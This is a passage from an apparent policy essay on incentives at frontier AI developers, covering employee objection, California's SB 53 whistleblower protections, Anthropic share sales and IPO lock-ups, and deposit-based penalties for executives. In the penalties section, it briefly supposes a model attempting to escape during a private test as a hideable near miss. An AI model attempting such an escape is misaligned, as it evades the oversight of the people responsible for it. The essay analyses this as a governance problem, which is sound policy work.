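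Employees can also object without leaving. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly replied that Coxon was correct. A company that tolerates this from a senior employee has made objecting less risky for the others, though a junior researcher might reasonably expect less patience. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids large frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk.

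Deferring bonuses for seven years would give executives a reason to be careful, but it would also give the company leverage over anyone who might complain. A deposit avoids most of this problem if an independent body holds it and returns it on schedule to people who resign or are dismissed, unless their own work helped cause a near miss.

### Selling shares

Employees and founders can also reduce their exposure by selling shares. In 2025, Anthropic let staff who had worked there at least two years sell the company up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. While still private, Anthropic arranged employee sales worth billions of dollars in total, according to a report relayed by Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026).

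At the listing in November, existing shareholders sold 23.65 million shares, worth just under $2 billion. The founders' planned sales of about $260 million each would account for most of that. Lock-up agreements temporarily bar holders from selling most of the remaining stock. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most can sell only through plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must wait 60 days between making a plan and selling.

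The founders have to wait longest to sell their stock. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that they cannot sell most of it for 365 days. Canelakes adds that the restriction could end sooner, after third-quarter 2027 results, and that founders may be able to sell some shares after about 180 days.

Lock-ups exist to stop a flood of sales from depressing the share price, and they make poor safety rules. A founder who expects to sell in late 2027 cares most about the price at that time. A rushed release that raised the price by then and caused a disaster in 2029 would cost the founder nothing on the shares already sold. The advance sales plans are more useful because they keep an employee who learns about a failed safety test from quickly selling before the public finds out.

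A founder who had sold all their shares would no longer gain from skipping precautions, but would also have nothing left in the company to lose. Requiring founders to leave part of the proceeds of each sale on deposit for several years would restore some of the risk of loss without restoring the gain from skipping precautions.

### How personal penalties can backfire

An executive with $3 billion on deposit who discovers a near miss that nobody else has noticed can keep the full deposit by hiding the incident. The company would then repeat the mistake, and its rivals would never learn from it. To encourage reporting, American aviation regulators usually waive the penalty for pilots who accidentally break a rule and report it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. A deposit rule could similarly let executives who report promptly keep most of their deposits.

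In the New England study, the bankers with more to lose admitted their losses sooner, which gives some reason to think concealment is not inevitable. But a borrower's default is hard to hide for long, whereas a model's attempt to escape during a private test might leave no trace outside the company.

Penalties also affect who takes the job. Suppose one candidate for chief executive believes a careful developer has a 10% chance of a near miss and another believes the chance is 1%. With $3 billion on deposit, the cautious candidate expects to lose $300 million and the confident one $30 million. If the company offers an extra $300 million to whoever accepts the deposit, the cautious candidate expects only to break even, while the confident one expects to gain $270 million. The confident candidate may also decide not to take care. If that candidate believes the chance of a near miss is 2% without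 care and 1% with it, taking care reduces the expected loss by only $30 million but costs $250 million.

A regulator could reduce this problem by judging candidates' records and beliefs before they take the job, as British regulators already do for the most senior bankers. Opponents of pay limits at banks also argue that restrictions drive good executives away, and at a frontier developer the most worried people might leave first.

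No one could confiscate an executive's deposit or send them to prison after human extinction, so a penalty could only have an effect if it were imposed beforehand. A near miss may prompt such a penalty, but some dangerous systems might never cause one, a limitation Weil accepts in his own proposal. A regulator could still punish executives for skipping required tests, but this would help only if the rules required the right tests.
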